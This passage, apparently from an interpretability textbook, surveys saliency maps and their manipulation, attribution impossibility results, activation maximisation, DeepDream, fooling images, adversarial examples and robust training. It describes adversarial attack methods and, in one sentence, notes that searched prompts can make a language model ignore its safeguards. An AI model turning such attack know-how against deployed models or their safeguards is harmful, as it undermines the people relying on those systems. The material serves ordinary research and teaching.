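Anders and colleagues trained image classifiers whose saliency maps showed the number 42. The maps had an SSIM of about 0.8 with the target, while accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. A single manipulated network produced misleading maps with the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

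Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the surface of realistic inputs, where the original and manipulated networks have to agree. In the loan example, this gives about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03) for both classifiers. Finding the surface is difficult. It took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, and they expect it to be a challenge for ImageNet.

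Maps can also differ between networks that nobody has manipulated. *Signal or noise?* compares networks that classify electrocardiograms and differ only in the random seed used in training. All performed well, but the average correlation between their maps was only 0.52. The networks may have learned to use different features, in which case accurate maps would differ too.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn about the heart from the maps, and it may be unavoidable when features are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two features carry the same information, two equally accurate networks may rely on different ones. Ranking the features as tied would be stable, but it would misdescribe both networks.

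### Equal attributions and opposite responses

Networks that behave differently can also have the same attribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies the use of attributions to predict how a network will respond to a change in one feature.

Take three functions of a single input x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1:

- f(x) = x.
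- h(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, where it reaches 1.5, and 2 − x after that.
- k(x) = 2 − 3x up to x = 0.5, and x after that.

With only one input, completeness determines the score, which is the output at 1 minus the output at 0.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| h | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| k | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1.1 |

The functions f and h get the same attribution, but raising x increases one and decreases the other. The functions f and k are identical near x = 1 but get opposite attributions because they differ near the baseline.

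With several inputs, the argument also requires the method to be linear. Bilodeau and colleagues call a method linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. One input's function in such a sum could be either f or h, and that input's score would be 1 in both cases. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are complete and linear. Switching to another method with similar properties may not help, since *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

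The main theorem treats the problem as a test. A user sees a feature's attribution and has to choose between two descriptions of the network near the input, such as "raising the feature raises the output" and "raising the feature lowers the output". For any rule the user might follow, let p be the lowest probability of a correct answer among networks that fit the first description, and q the lowest among those that fit the second. Tossing a coin gives p + q = 1, and so does always giving the same answer. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for every complete and linear method,

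p + q ≤ 1,

so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that interest the user. It also assumes that the class of possible networks is rich enough that a network's behaviour near the input does not determine its behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition because they can represent any piecewise linear function. Linear models do not meet it, and their attributions show how they respond.

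This is a worst-case result, so attributions may still be informative for the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result for a much simpler class of functions, a × xⁿ − x, where a is random. Under certain conditions on the baseline, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of these functions.

The attributions in the table correctly account for the difference between the output and the baseline, but it is a mistake to use them to predict the effect of a small change. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, but a score of zero doesn't justify that conclusion.

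### Experiments and direct queries

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images, to see whether real networks behave better than the worst case. For each network, they took 20 test examples and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then checked whether attributions could predict if raising the feature would increase the output and if the output was unusually sensitive to it.

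SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing. But each image test changed only one pixel, so this result does not contradict the deletion experiments in which removing many highlighted pixels lowered the network's confidence.

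The theorem need not apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient doesn't use a baseline. At x = 1 the gradient is 1 for f and −1 for h, so it correctly distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the changes to that feature are small enough. How small they must be depends on how sharply the network's output bends. In the example where S is the larger of u and v, the gradient for v is zero at u = 1.01 and v = 1, but raising v by 0.02 raises the output by 0.01.

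For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and querying the network directly. Suppose the question is whether raising a feature by up to δ ever changes the output by at least ε, and the output can change by at most L per unit of change in the feature. After n queries at random points, the guaranteed chance of detecting such an effect is

1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))ⁿ.

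With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries have about a 92% chance of detecting the effect, and a feature with no effect never causes a false alarm.

The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels where a watermark might appear, an over 90% chance of success takes roughly 20,000 queries, and an exhaustive search over a whole photograph is infeasible. A more specific suspicion can take far fewer queries to test, as DeGrave and colleagues showed by swapping the markers on their X-rays.

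## Constructing an input by following the gradient

Searching with random queries is impractical when many pixels can vary together. The input gradient greatly reduces the computation needed, because one backward pass gives a direction for changing every pixel at once to raise a chosen output. Activation maximisation repeatedly computes this gradient and changes the image slightly in that direction, so a network trained to classify images can be used to generate them.

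### The procedure

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. It has five steps:

1. Choose an output to raise, such as a class's logit, one unit inside the network, or one filter's responses at every position.
2. Choose a starting image, often random noise, and run the network on it.
3. Backpropagate from the chosen output to the pixels, keeping the weights fixed.
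4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
5. Run the network on the new image and repeat until the output stops rising or a set number of steps has passed.

As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out, this works on any network whose input gradient one can compute.

On its own, the procedure may never settle. The three-unit network from earlier computes

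f = ReLU(x1) − 2 × ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x2 − 3).

If x1 = t and x2 = −t, then f = t for any positive t, so f has no maximum and the inputs would grow forever. Most versions therefore subtract a penalty:

maximise a(x) − λ × R(x).

Here a(x) is the chosen output, R(x) is large for images that the researcher wants to avoid, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. With a step size of η, each step is

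x ← x + η × (∂a/∂x − λ × ∂R/∂x).

The first term raises the output and the second lowers the penalty. For the penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used, R(x) = ‖x‖², the second term shrinks every pixel value slightly towards zero. For the three-unit network, the best input is (2.5, −2.5) when λ = 0.1, which gives f = 2.5, and (0.5, −0.5) when λ = 0.5, which gives f = 0.5.

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) interprets the penalty as a prior, an assumption about which images are likely. The squared penalty amounts to assuming that pixel values follow a normal distribution around zero. Using no penalty treats every image, including pure noise, as equally likely.

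The choice of output also matters. An image that raises the logit for "hartebeest", an antelope, may raise the logit for the similar-looking "impala" even more, so it may not show what distinguishes the two. Maximising the probability takes the other classes into account, but Simonyan and colleagues got less distinct images that way. One possible reason, besides the one they gave, is that the gradient of a probability p contains p as a factor, so it is tiny if the class starts with a probability of 0.001. The gradient of log p doesn't have this factor, and Nguyen and colleagues report that maximising log p works well.

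### From single units to DeepDream

Erhan and colleagues kept the size of the input, ‖x‖, fixed by rescaling it after every step, instead of using a penalty. With the size fixed, the input that activates a first-layer unit most is the unit's own filter, scaled to that size. For deeper units, they used networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of natural images, and started from nine random images per unit. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern. When they tested each unit's pattern on the other units, it mostly activated only its own unit.

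Those networks were small and had smooth sigmoid units. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024) argue in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* that the starting image matters much more in modern ReLU networks. In their simplest example, the output is the sum of ReLU(x) over all pixels x, which range from −1 (black) to 1 (white). An all-white image gives the highest output, but a pixel that starts below zero has a gradient of zero, so it never changes.

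Simonyan and colleagues constructed images for chosen classes in 2013, and *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several penalties to get clearer pictures. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described the technique that became known as DeepDream in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog. They started from a photograph and amplified whatever a whole layer detected in it, without choosing a class.

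DeepDream does this by maximising the sum of the squares of the layer's activations. The gradient of a² is 2a, so a unit with an activation of 3 starts the backward pass with a signal of 6, while a unit with an activation of 1 starts with a signal of 2. The most active units therefore have the most influence on the image, which tends to make them even more active on the next pass. For example, a cloud that looks slightly like a bird gradually becomes a detailed bird.

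The result depends on the layer and the training data. Lower layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, and higher layers produced whole objects. One network, trained mostly on animals, filled an image of the sky with creatures such as a "Pig-Snail" and a "Camel-Bird". Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) reports that the released code led to a small art movement, while the researchers went on to study individual neurons.

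Mordvintsev and colleagues also made images for chosen classes, starting from noise. This worked poorly until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. In the images for "dumbbell", every dumbbell appeared with a muscular arm. The researchers suggested that the network might never have been trained on images of a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

### Penalties, random shifts and frequency space

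Gradient ascent without a prior usually produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit but has no pattern a person can recognize. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) compares the main ways to prevent this.

One method is to penalise high frequencies, meaning rapid changes from pixel to pixel. A common penalty is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with the values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 has a total variation of 4, while 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5 has 20. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. Both methods suppress real edges, since a clean edge adds to the penalty and blurring softens it. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges, reduces this problem.

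Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. This penalizes patterns that depend on exact alignment. For example, a ReLU unit with weights 1, −1, 1, −1 outputs 4 for a row of pixels with the same values, but 0 if the pattern shifts by one pixel. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They ran 2,560 steps for each picture.

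They also had the optimisation adjust waves instead of pixels. An image can be written as a sum of waves, from gradual shading to fine stripes, and the optimisation changes the strength of each one. Fine stripes are weak in natural photographs, so the method scales the waves to make fine detail change more slowly. A similar transformation accounts for the correlations between colours.

The direction of a gradient step depends on the variables used to describe the image. For example, two neighbouring pixels can be written as m + 0.1d and m − 0.1d, where m is their average brightness and d controls the difference between them. If the gradient for the pixels is (3, 1), a step along it changes the first pixel three times as much as the second. By the chain rule, the gradient is 3 + 1 = 4 for m and 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.2 for d. A step along this second gradient changes the pixels almost equally,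 in proportion to (4.02, 3.98).

After this change of coordinates, a small enough step still raises the output. Let the image be x = Az, where A is a fixed matrix and z holds the new coordinates. If g is the gradient for the pixels, the gradient for z is Aᵀg, and a step of size η changes the output by about η × ‖Aᵀg‖², which is never negative. The change of coordinates leaves the maxima where they were, but can change which one the ascent reaches. Olah and colleagues call it preconditioning, and couldn't tell whether it mainly speeds up the ascent or also steers it away from noise.

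### Image generators as priors

These methods improve local texture, but a picture made to raise "bell pepper" may still contain several fragments of pepper instead of one whole vegetable. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) addresses this with an image generator, a second network that turns a short list of numbers, the code, into a picture. If h is the code and G(h) the picture, the objective becomes

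maximise a(G(h)) − R(h).

The gradient goes back from the chosen unit to the picture, then through the generator to the code. The weights of both networks stay fixed. The code has 4,096 numbers, far fewer than the picture has pixels, and changing one number can alter many pixels at once. The pictures had more natural colours and a more coherent overall structure than those from earlier methods, but the pictures for any one unit varied little.

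A later version drew more varied pictures by adding noise and a learned prior for the code:

change in h = ε1 × gradient of log p(class | h) + ε2 × gradient of log p(h) + noise.

The first term moves the search towards pictures of the chosen class, and the second moves it towards codes that produce realistic pictures. The noise keeps the search from settling on a single result.

Researchers have since applied activation maximisation to image generators. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, studied Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes a picture by removing noise step by step from a compressed representation. They optimised this representation instead of the pixels. Without a suitable starting image, gradient ascent collapsed into noise for every unit they tried, so they generated a starting image by amplifying the chosen feature inside the generator.

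Some older remedies still helped. Filtering high frequencies out of the gradient improved or matched the result in nearly every comparison, and mild random shifts also helped. Penalising total variation helped with individual channels, but not with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a layer's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The pictures for these features were much clearer, and one feature produced human figures from several different starting pictures. Those starting pictures were mostly uniform grey-blue, so the figures came from the ascent. But Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the results by eye, after tuning their settings on 30 channels and 30 features.

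### The cost of a strong prior

A stronger prior makes the picture more recognisable, but less of its content comes from the network under study. Olah and colleagues describe a range from no prior, through penalties and random shifts, to generators and finally to searching a collection of real photographs. The photographs are realistic, but they contain many things unrelated to the unit. If a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a unit, the unit might be responding to the bird or to the branch.

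A prior can also hide what the network responds to. In the three-unit network, f is high when x1 is high and x2 is low. The squared penalty with λ = 0.1 gave (2.5, −2.5), which preserves this pattern. Also subtracting a total variation penalty of 0.5 × |x1 − x2| changes the best input to (0, 0), which is perfectly smooth but no longer shows the pattern.

The effect is harder to notice with a generator. Suppose a unit responds only to fur, but the generator has learned to draw fur only on whole animals. The picture would then show an animal with a face and legs. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it can be unclear whether a visible feature comes from the prior or the network. They found that their generator could also draw blurry images, cut-up images and images with swapped colour channels, so it did not make everything look natural. This finding is reassuring only about those distortions,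 and it doesn't show where any given detail came from.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) put the trade-off in mathematical terms in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. Let p(x) be the probability of an image among natural photographs and s(x) the activation of the chosen feature. They look for a new distribution q that has a given average activation and otherwise stays as close to p as possible, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution is

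q(x) = p(x) × exp(β × s(x)) / Z,

where β sets how strongly activation counts and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are three kinds of photograph, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and activations of 0, 2 and 4. With β = 1, the new probabilities are about 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26. The photographs that excite the feature most become 26 times as common, but the others don't disappear.

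An image with p(x) = 0 stays at zero however strongly it activates the feature. This method will therefore never show a pattern that no photograph contains, even if the feature responds most strongly to that pattern. Zhou, Luo and colleagues accept that their prior may miss such evidence. The omission does little harm when studying what the feature responds to in ordinary photographs, but it matters when trying to find everything that can excite the feature.

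The new method uses a diffusion model, the same kind of generator as Stable Diffusion, and adds the gradient of the activation at each denoising step. It was compared with other methods on 100 features of the vision network DINOv3. All the methods were tuned to reach similar activations, with averages between about 15 and 17, which makes the comparison fairer than most because a method could otherwise produce prettier pictures at a lower activation. Four people rated how clearly each set of pictures showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for an activation maximisation method and 1.95 for one that optimises a text prompt for a generator. The ratings don't measure whether people identified the feature correctly.

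### Taking steps along guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation produces cleaner maps than the plain gradient, but the three-unit network shows a problem with using it to construct pictures. At (1, 1), f is −3, and the three backward rules give the directions computed earlier. The table shows how f changes when each step adds 0.1 times the direction to the input, with the direction recomputed every time.

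| Rule | Direction at (1, 1) | f after one step | f after seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (−1, −2) | −2.5 | 0.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 0) | −3.1 | −3.7 |
| DeconvNet | (1, 1) | −3.3 | −5.1 |

Only the plain gradient raises f. Both modified rules lower it at every step because they block the signal from ReLU(x1 + x2), the unit that reduces f as the inputs increase. Smaller steps would still lower f, but more slowly.

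For a small step of size η in any direction v, the output changes by about

η × (g · v),

where g is the true input gradient and g · v is the sum of the products of their entries. If v is the gradient itself, the change is η × ‖g‖², which is positive unless the gradient is zero. For a modified signal, g · v can have either sign. In the example it is 5 for the plain gradient, −1 for guided backpropagation and −3 for DeconvNet.

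In a network with one hidden layer, guided backpropagation splits the gradient into a part it keeps, v, and a part it discards, n. Since g = v + n,

g · v = ‖v‖² + n · v.

A small step along v therefore raises the output unless the discarded part opposes v too strongly. In the three-unit network, v is (1, 0) and n is (−2, −2), so the sum is 1 − 2 = −1 and the step lowers the output. In the earlier two-pixel network, guided backpropagation discarded nothing at (3, 1), so a small step along v would raise the logit.

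Even when the output rises, the step may be largely unrelated to the chosen class. Nie and colleagues proved that guided backpropagation in a random convolutional network returns approximately the input image. A small step in that direction adds a faint copy of the image to itself, which mainly increases its contrast. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the image by 1.1 also multiplies every logit by 1.1, so the positive logits rise, the negative ones fall, and their order stays the same.

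A trained network's guided map hardly depends on the class, so repeated steps along it would probably strengthen much the same outlines for "cat" as for "dog". Steps that started from noise would probably strengthen the noise. DeepDream also strengthens what is already in the picture, but it follows the true gradient of an objective that rewards this, so the chosen activations do rise.

### Modified gradients that researchers have used

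Few published studies have used modified gradients to construct images, and none seem to have used guided backpropagation itself. These studies mostly change the forward mask without adding a backward mask, so the modified gradient can still carry evidence against the chosen output.

Linse and colleagues proposed ProxyGrad, which runs the original network forward but lets a small fraction of the backward signal through inactive ReLUs. They used ResNet18 to construct images for ImageNet classes, with steps of equal length for both methods, and measured each image's class activation in the original network. The table gives the approximate average activations.

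| Steps | Blur and small rotations? | True gradient | ProxyGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 40 | 50 |
| 10 | Yes | 30 | 40 |
| 500 | No | 300 | 330 |
| 500 | Yes | 100 | 130 |

ProxyGrad isn't guaranteed to increase the output at every step either, but a step that lowers the output can sometimes lead to a higher maximum. For example, suppose a single pixel x ranges from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and the output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−0.2x). At x = −0.5 the true gradient is −0.2, so gradient ascent moves the pixel to black, where the output is 0.2. If ProxyGrad lets inactive ReLUs pass back 30% of their signal, the gradient is replaced by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the pixel moves toward white instead. The output first falls to 0 at x = 0, then rises to 1 at white.

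Activations began to fall when the fraction was too large. At 30%, the modified rule also added what looked like animal faces, which have no obvious connection to the class, to the image for "poncho". Linse and colleagues speculate that this happened because part of ResNet18 specialises in faces.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks* (Satkiewicz, 2025) constructs images using a signal computed with the gradual ReLU gates described earlier. Ten steps along this signal, starting from photographs, produced clear features of the target class in three classifiers. With the true gradient, the features were "barely discernible". The changes were not tiny, since the limit for a 224 × 224 colour photograph allowed a typical change of about 0.26 per value on a scale from −1 to 1. The paper shows pictures but does not compare the logits, so the signal may produce more recognisable changes without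 raising the class score any faster.

Some software uses a modified backward rule only for the first steps of the ascent. The code in *Source code for visual.redirect_relu* replaces the network's ReLUs for the first 16 steps with versions that have a different backward rule, then switches back. The remaining steps follow the true gradient, which limits how much error the modified rule can introduce.

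### Text

Pixels can change by small amounts, but a language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model represents each token as a list of numbers. The gradient shows how to change those numbers to raise a chosen unit's activation, but the new numbers usually don't correspond to any token. Suppose each token had just one number, and the available tokens were at 0, 1 and 4. A step from 0 to 0.3 would raise the unit's activation slightly, but rounding to the nearest token would undo the step. A jump to 1 or 4 would reach a token, but the gradient at 0 may be a poor guide to the activation there. Some interpretability work has therefore searched existing text for passages that strongly activate a unit. A textbook chapter, also called *Feature Visualization*, describes a text network in which researchers found units for line endings and web addresses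 by studying activations on the training data. Searching for prompts with a chosen effect can also be harmful, because some prompts can get a language model to ignore its safeguards.

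## Why some constructed inputs look like noise and others like objects

Without a penalty or prior, gradient ascent can produce an image that looks like static to a person but that an ordinary classifier labels a bell pepper with nearly 100% confidence, as in an example from the survey by Nguyen and colleagues. Much the same procedure produces recognisable animals and objects when the network has been trained to resist small changes to its input. Gradient ascent only adds multiples of the input gradient to the starting image, so if the gradients look like noise, everything it adds will too. The difference must therefore come from the gradients, and from what training has made the network respond to.

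### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) had hoped to produce recognisable pictures. They started from the average of the ImageNet photographs plus faint noise and followed the gradient until the classifier AlexNet gave the chosen class a probability of 99.99%. Most of the results were unrecognisable, and they called these "fooling images". A penalty on large pixel values made the images easier to recognise but slightly lowered the network's confidence.

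Fooling images don't require gradients. Nguyen and colleagues also used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps the ones that get a higher probability. With a handwritten-digit classifier, it reached 99.99% confidence for every digit in fewer than 50 generations. ImageNet was harder, with a median confidence over the 1,000 classes of 21.59% after 20,000 generations of changing pixels independently, although 45 classes reached 99%. A version that favoured symmetry and repetition reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

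The more regular images usually contained something relevant to the class. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many repeated one element, and removing some copies often lowered the network's confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned parts and textures more than the overall structure of objects. To get a high score, an image only needs features that distinguish the class from others.

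They suggest that the problem arises because a classifier learns only the probability of each class given an image. This divides up the whole space of possible images, including vast regions that contain no photographs. An image can therefore be deep inside the "starfish" region and still be far from any picture of a starfish. A model that also learned how likely each image is could be less confident in its answer when an image is unlikely.

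Retraining helped only in some cases. When Nguyen and colleagues added fooling images to ImageNet as an extra class, the network's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from a similar generator into the extra class, so it had partly learned the generator's style. For handwritten digits, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference.

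### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had already found a related weakness using real photographs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a photograph that would produce a chosen wrong label, and got a network to label various photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 for pixel values between 0 and 1, too small to see. The altered images often fooled networks with other designs or other training data, so the cause can't be a quirk of one network's weights.

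Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even a linear classifier has this weakness if its input has enough dimensions. Tiny changes to many pixels add up when each follows the sign of its weight, which is also the reason given earlier for unstable maps. If n weights have an average size m and each input value changes by ε in this way, the logit rises by ε × m × n.

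Suppose a photograph has 150,000 values, every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 0.007, about one brightness level in an ordinary image file. The logit then rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 10.5. In a two-class classifier, this would raise a logit of −5 to 5.5 and the probability from 0.7% to 99.6%.

Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel out, so the logit typically moves by 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,000, or about 0.03. A network can therefore be almost unaffected by ordinary noise and still give a different answer when equally faint changes all push the logit in the same direction.

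If each pixel can change only by a fixed amount, the pattern that changes a linear classifier's output the most copies the signs of the weights, so it looks like an object only if the weights do. Goodfellow and colleagues tested such a pattern on a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Adding the pattern raised the error rate to 99%, and the pattern had no obvious connection to either digit.

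For deeper networks, they replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss:

change = ε × sign(gradient of the loss).

This is the fast gradient sign method, and it needs only one backward pass. With ε = 0.25 and pixel values between 0 and 1, a deeper digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes.

The starting image can be random noise. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave the digit classifier random noise, it assigned a probability above 50% to some digit 98.35% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a single gradient step turned random noise into a fooling image for a chosen class in 75.3% of attempts.

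They also tested networks of RBF units, which respond strongly only near a stored pattern, so their output doesn't keep growing in any direction. These networks made no confident mistakes on random noise. The networks misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%. This is good evidence that linear growth away from the training data causes the extreme confidence, although the researchers couldn't train deep RBF networks to work well. A model that learned the distribution of the images as well as the labels misclassified 97.5% of the adversarial digits, so learning how likely images are is not a sufficient defence, at least in that form.

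*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear explanation. It reports that the line from a photograph to its adversarial version crosses many of the regions in which a ReLU network is linear, and that gradient-sign directions tend to cross more of them than random directions do. This contradicts the assumption that the network is linear along that line. But small changes can still add up across many regions if the gradients in those regions point in broadly similar directions, so the finding doesn't refute the whole argument.

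An attacker can also change a few pixels a lot instead of changing every pixel slightly. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues used a saliency map to choose which pixels to change. They used the gradients of the network's outputs to score each pixel by how useful it would be for reaching a chosen wrong class, then altered the pixels with the best scores. On handwritten digits, this succeeded 97.10% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels.

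### Weak features and robust training

The linear argument shows how small changes can add up, but not why training would produce weights that look like noise. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a reason using a simple classification problem. Each example has a label of 1 or −1 and one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each equal to a small number η times the label, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

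Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each feature is nearly useless alone, but for a label of 1 their average has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of only 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature. But shifting every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, a tiny change compared with the noise in each feature, moves the mean to −0.03, and the classifier is then right only 0.1% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on this problem is right at most 19% of the time when an attacker can shift each feature by this much.

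The averaging classifier has a gradient of 1/10,000 for each weak feature and zero for the strong one. Gradient ascent would therefore change 10,000 features imperceptibly and leave the one conspicuous feature unchanged. The gradient would look like noise, but it would correctly show which features the classifier uses.

Adversarial training removes the incentive to rely on weak features. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training examples, while adversarial training minimises

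average over examples of [max over small changes δ of loss(x + δ)].

Before each weight update, the training program searches for the change to a training example that most increases the current network's error, then trains the network on the altered example. In the simple problem, this produces a classifier that relies on the strong feature. Its accuracy is 95% with or without an attack, and its gradient points along the strong feature.

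Image classifiers behave similarly. When Tsipras and colleagues displayed the loss gradients of robust networks, these followed the object's visible features much more closely than those of ordinary networks did. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) then used such gradients to generate pictures in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. For each class, they fitted a normal distribution to its photographs, sampled a blurry starting image from that distribution, and took gradient steps towards the class while limiting the total distance from the start. With a robust ResNet-50 and no image prior in the objective, they produced recognisable pictures, although the starting images supplied some of the class's typical colours and layout.

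Santurkar and colleagues compared the robust classifier's pictures with those from BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. On ImageNet, the classifier had a better Inception Score (259.0 against 233.1), which is higher when another classifier labels the pictures confidently. It did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance (36.0 against 7.4), which measures how far generated pictures are from real ones. They explain that the robust classifier's pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to raise the confidence of other classifiers too. The Fréchet Inception Distance is therefore the better guide to realism.

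The robust ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate, so recognisable gradients don't require an accurate network. They depend on what the network has to learn for its task. Gradient ascent on robust networks trained to tell horses from zebras could add stripes to a horse, but one version changed the background instead, apparently because the background was enough to separate the two classes.

### Why robust gradients resemble objects

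Tsipras and colleagues attribute the resemblance to invariance. People don't notice tiny pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore them has to rely on features closer to those people use. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that claims about this alignment with human vision rest mostly on looking at visualisations.

In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an image generator to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's logits alone, without using input gradients. Four people compared reconstructions of 64 photographs and judged the one from the robust network closer to the original 76.5% of the time. With so few judges this is modest evidence, but it suggests that robust training changes the information in the logits as well as the appearance of the gradients.

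Srinivas and Fleuret propose an explanation based on probability. The logits S_i of any classifier can also define a model of the images themselves:

p(image, class i) = exp(S_i(image)) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating the probability of each class from this formula gives the usual softmax, so the classifications stay the same. But the logarithm of the formula is the logit minus a constant. The input gradient is therefore the slope of the log-probability of images in the class, and gradient ascent climbs towards the images that this implicit model rates as most likely.

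Under this interpretation, ascent produces noise when the implicit model matches real images poorly. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee a good match, because adding the same function of the input to every logit changes the implicit model but not the loss. Srinivas and Fleuret found that an ordinary network gave noisy photographs higher logits, on average, than the originals.

To test the idea, they trained classifiers on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and improved the match with score matching. This method adds a penalty based on the average, over the training images, of

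(sum of the second derivatives of S) + ½ × ‖gradient of S‖².

The first term is lower when the logits curve downward around real images, and the second is lower when they are flat there. Minimising their sum fits the slope of the implicit model to that of the data's true distribution. Suppose the data are single numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and the logit is −c × x²/2. The penalty averages −c + 2c², which is lowest at c = 1/4. The implicit model exp(−x²/8) is then a normal distribution with a variance of 4, like the data.

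Srinivas and Fleuret also trained one network to make the match worse and another with a penalty on the size of the gradient. They ran gradient ascent on each and measured how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Constructed images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Worse match | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
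| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |

None of the images looked realistic, but those from the last two networks were smoother and less noisy. The fall to 16.4% supports the explanation, but the gradient penalty's success complicates it. That penalty isn't designed to model the data, yet it beat score matching, so smoother logits may be enough. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that adversarial training works in a similar way, since it also tends to restrain the gradient, but they don't test this.

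Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, argue that a penalty on one class's gradient can miss unreliable features tied to other classes. They penalise the gradient of the image's implicit log-probability regardless of class. This gradient is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. In a test with images that paired a digit with a meaningless block, this penalty reduced the block's importance in saliency maps.

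More recently, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) argues that gradients resemble objects when a network is relatively insensitive to changes that lead away from natural images. Suppose that images have two pixels, a and b, and that b is always zero in real images. The logits a + 5b and a + 0.1b are then equal for every real image. But ascent on the first changes b five times as fast as a, so the input quickly stops resembling a real image. Ascent on the second, which is much less sensitive to b, changes almost nothing but a.

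This account predicts that too much robustness does harm, because the network also stops responding to differences between real images. The paper compared input gradients with independent estimates of the slope of the data's log-probability, using a measure of how similar two images look to people. For all three training methods on CIFAR-10, similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. On small ImageNet pictures, excessively robust networks lost both accuracy and similarity. These results are compatible with the implicit-model account but hard to explain if robustness in itself makes gradients clearer. They also help identify the networks for which the implicit-model account works best.

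### Whether clearer maps are more faithful

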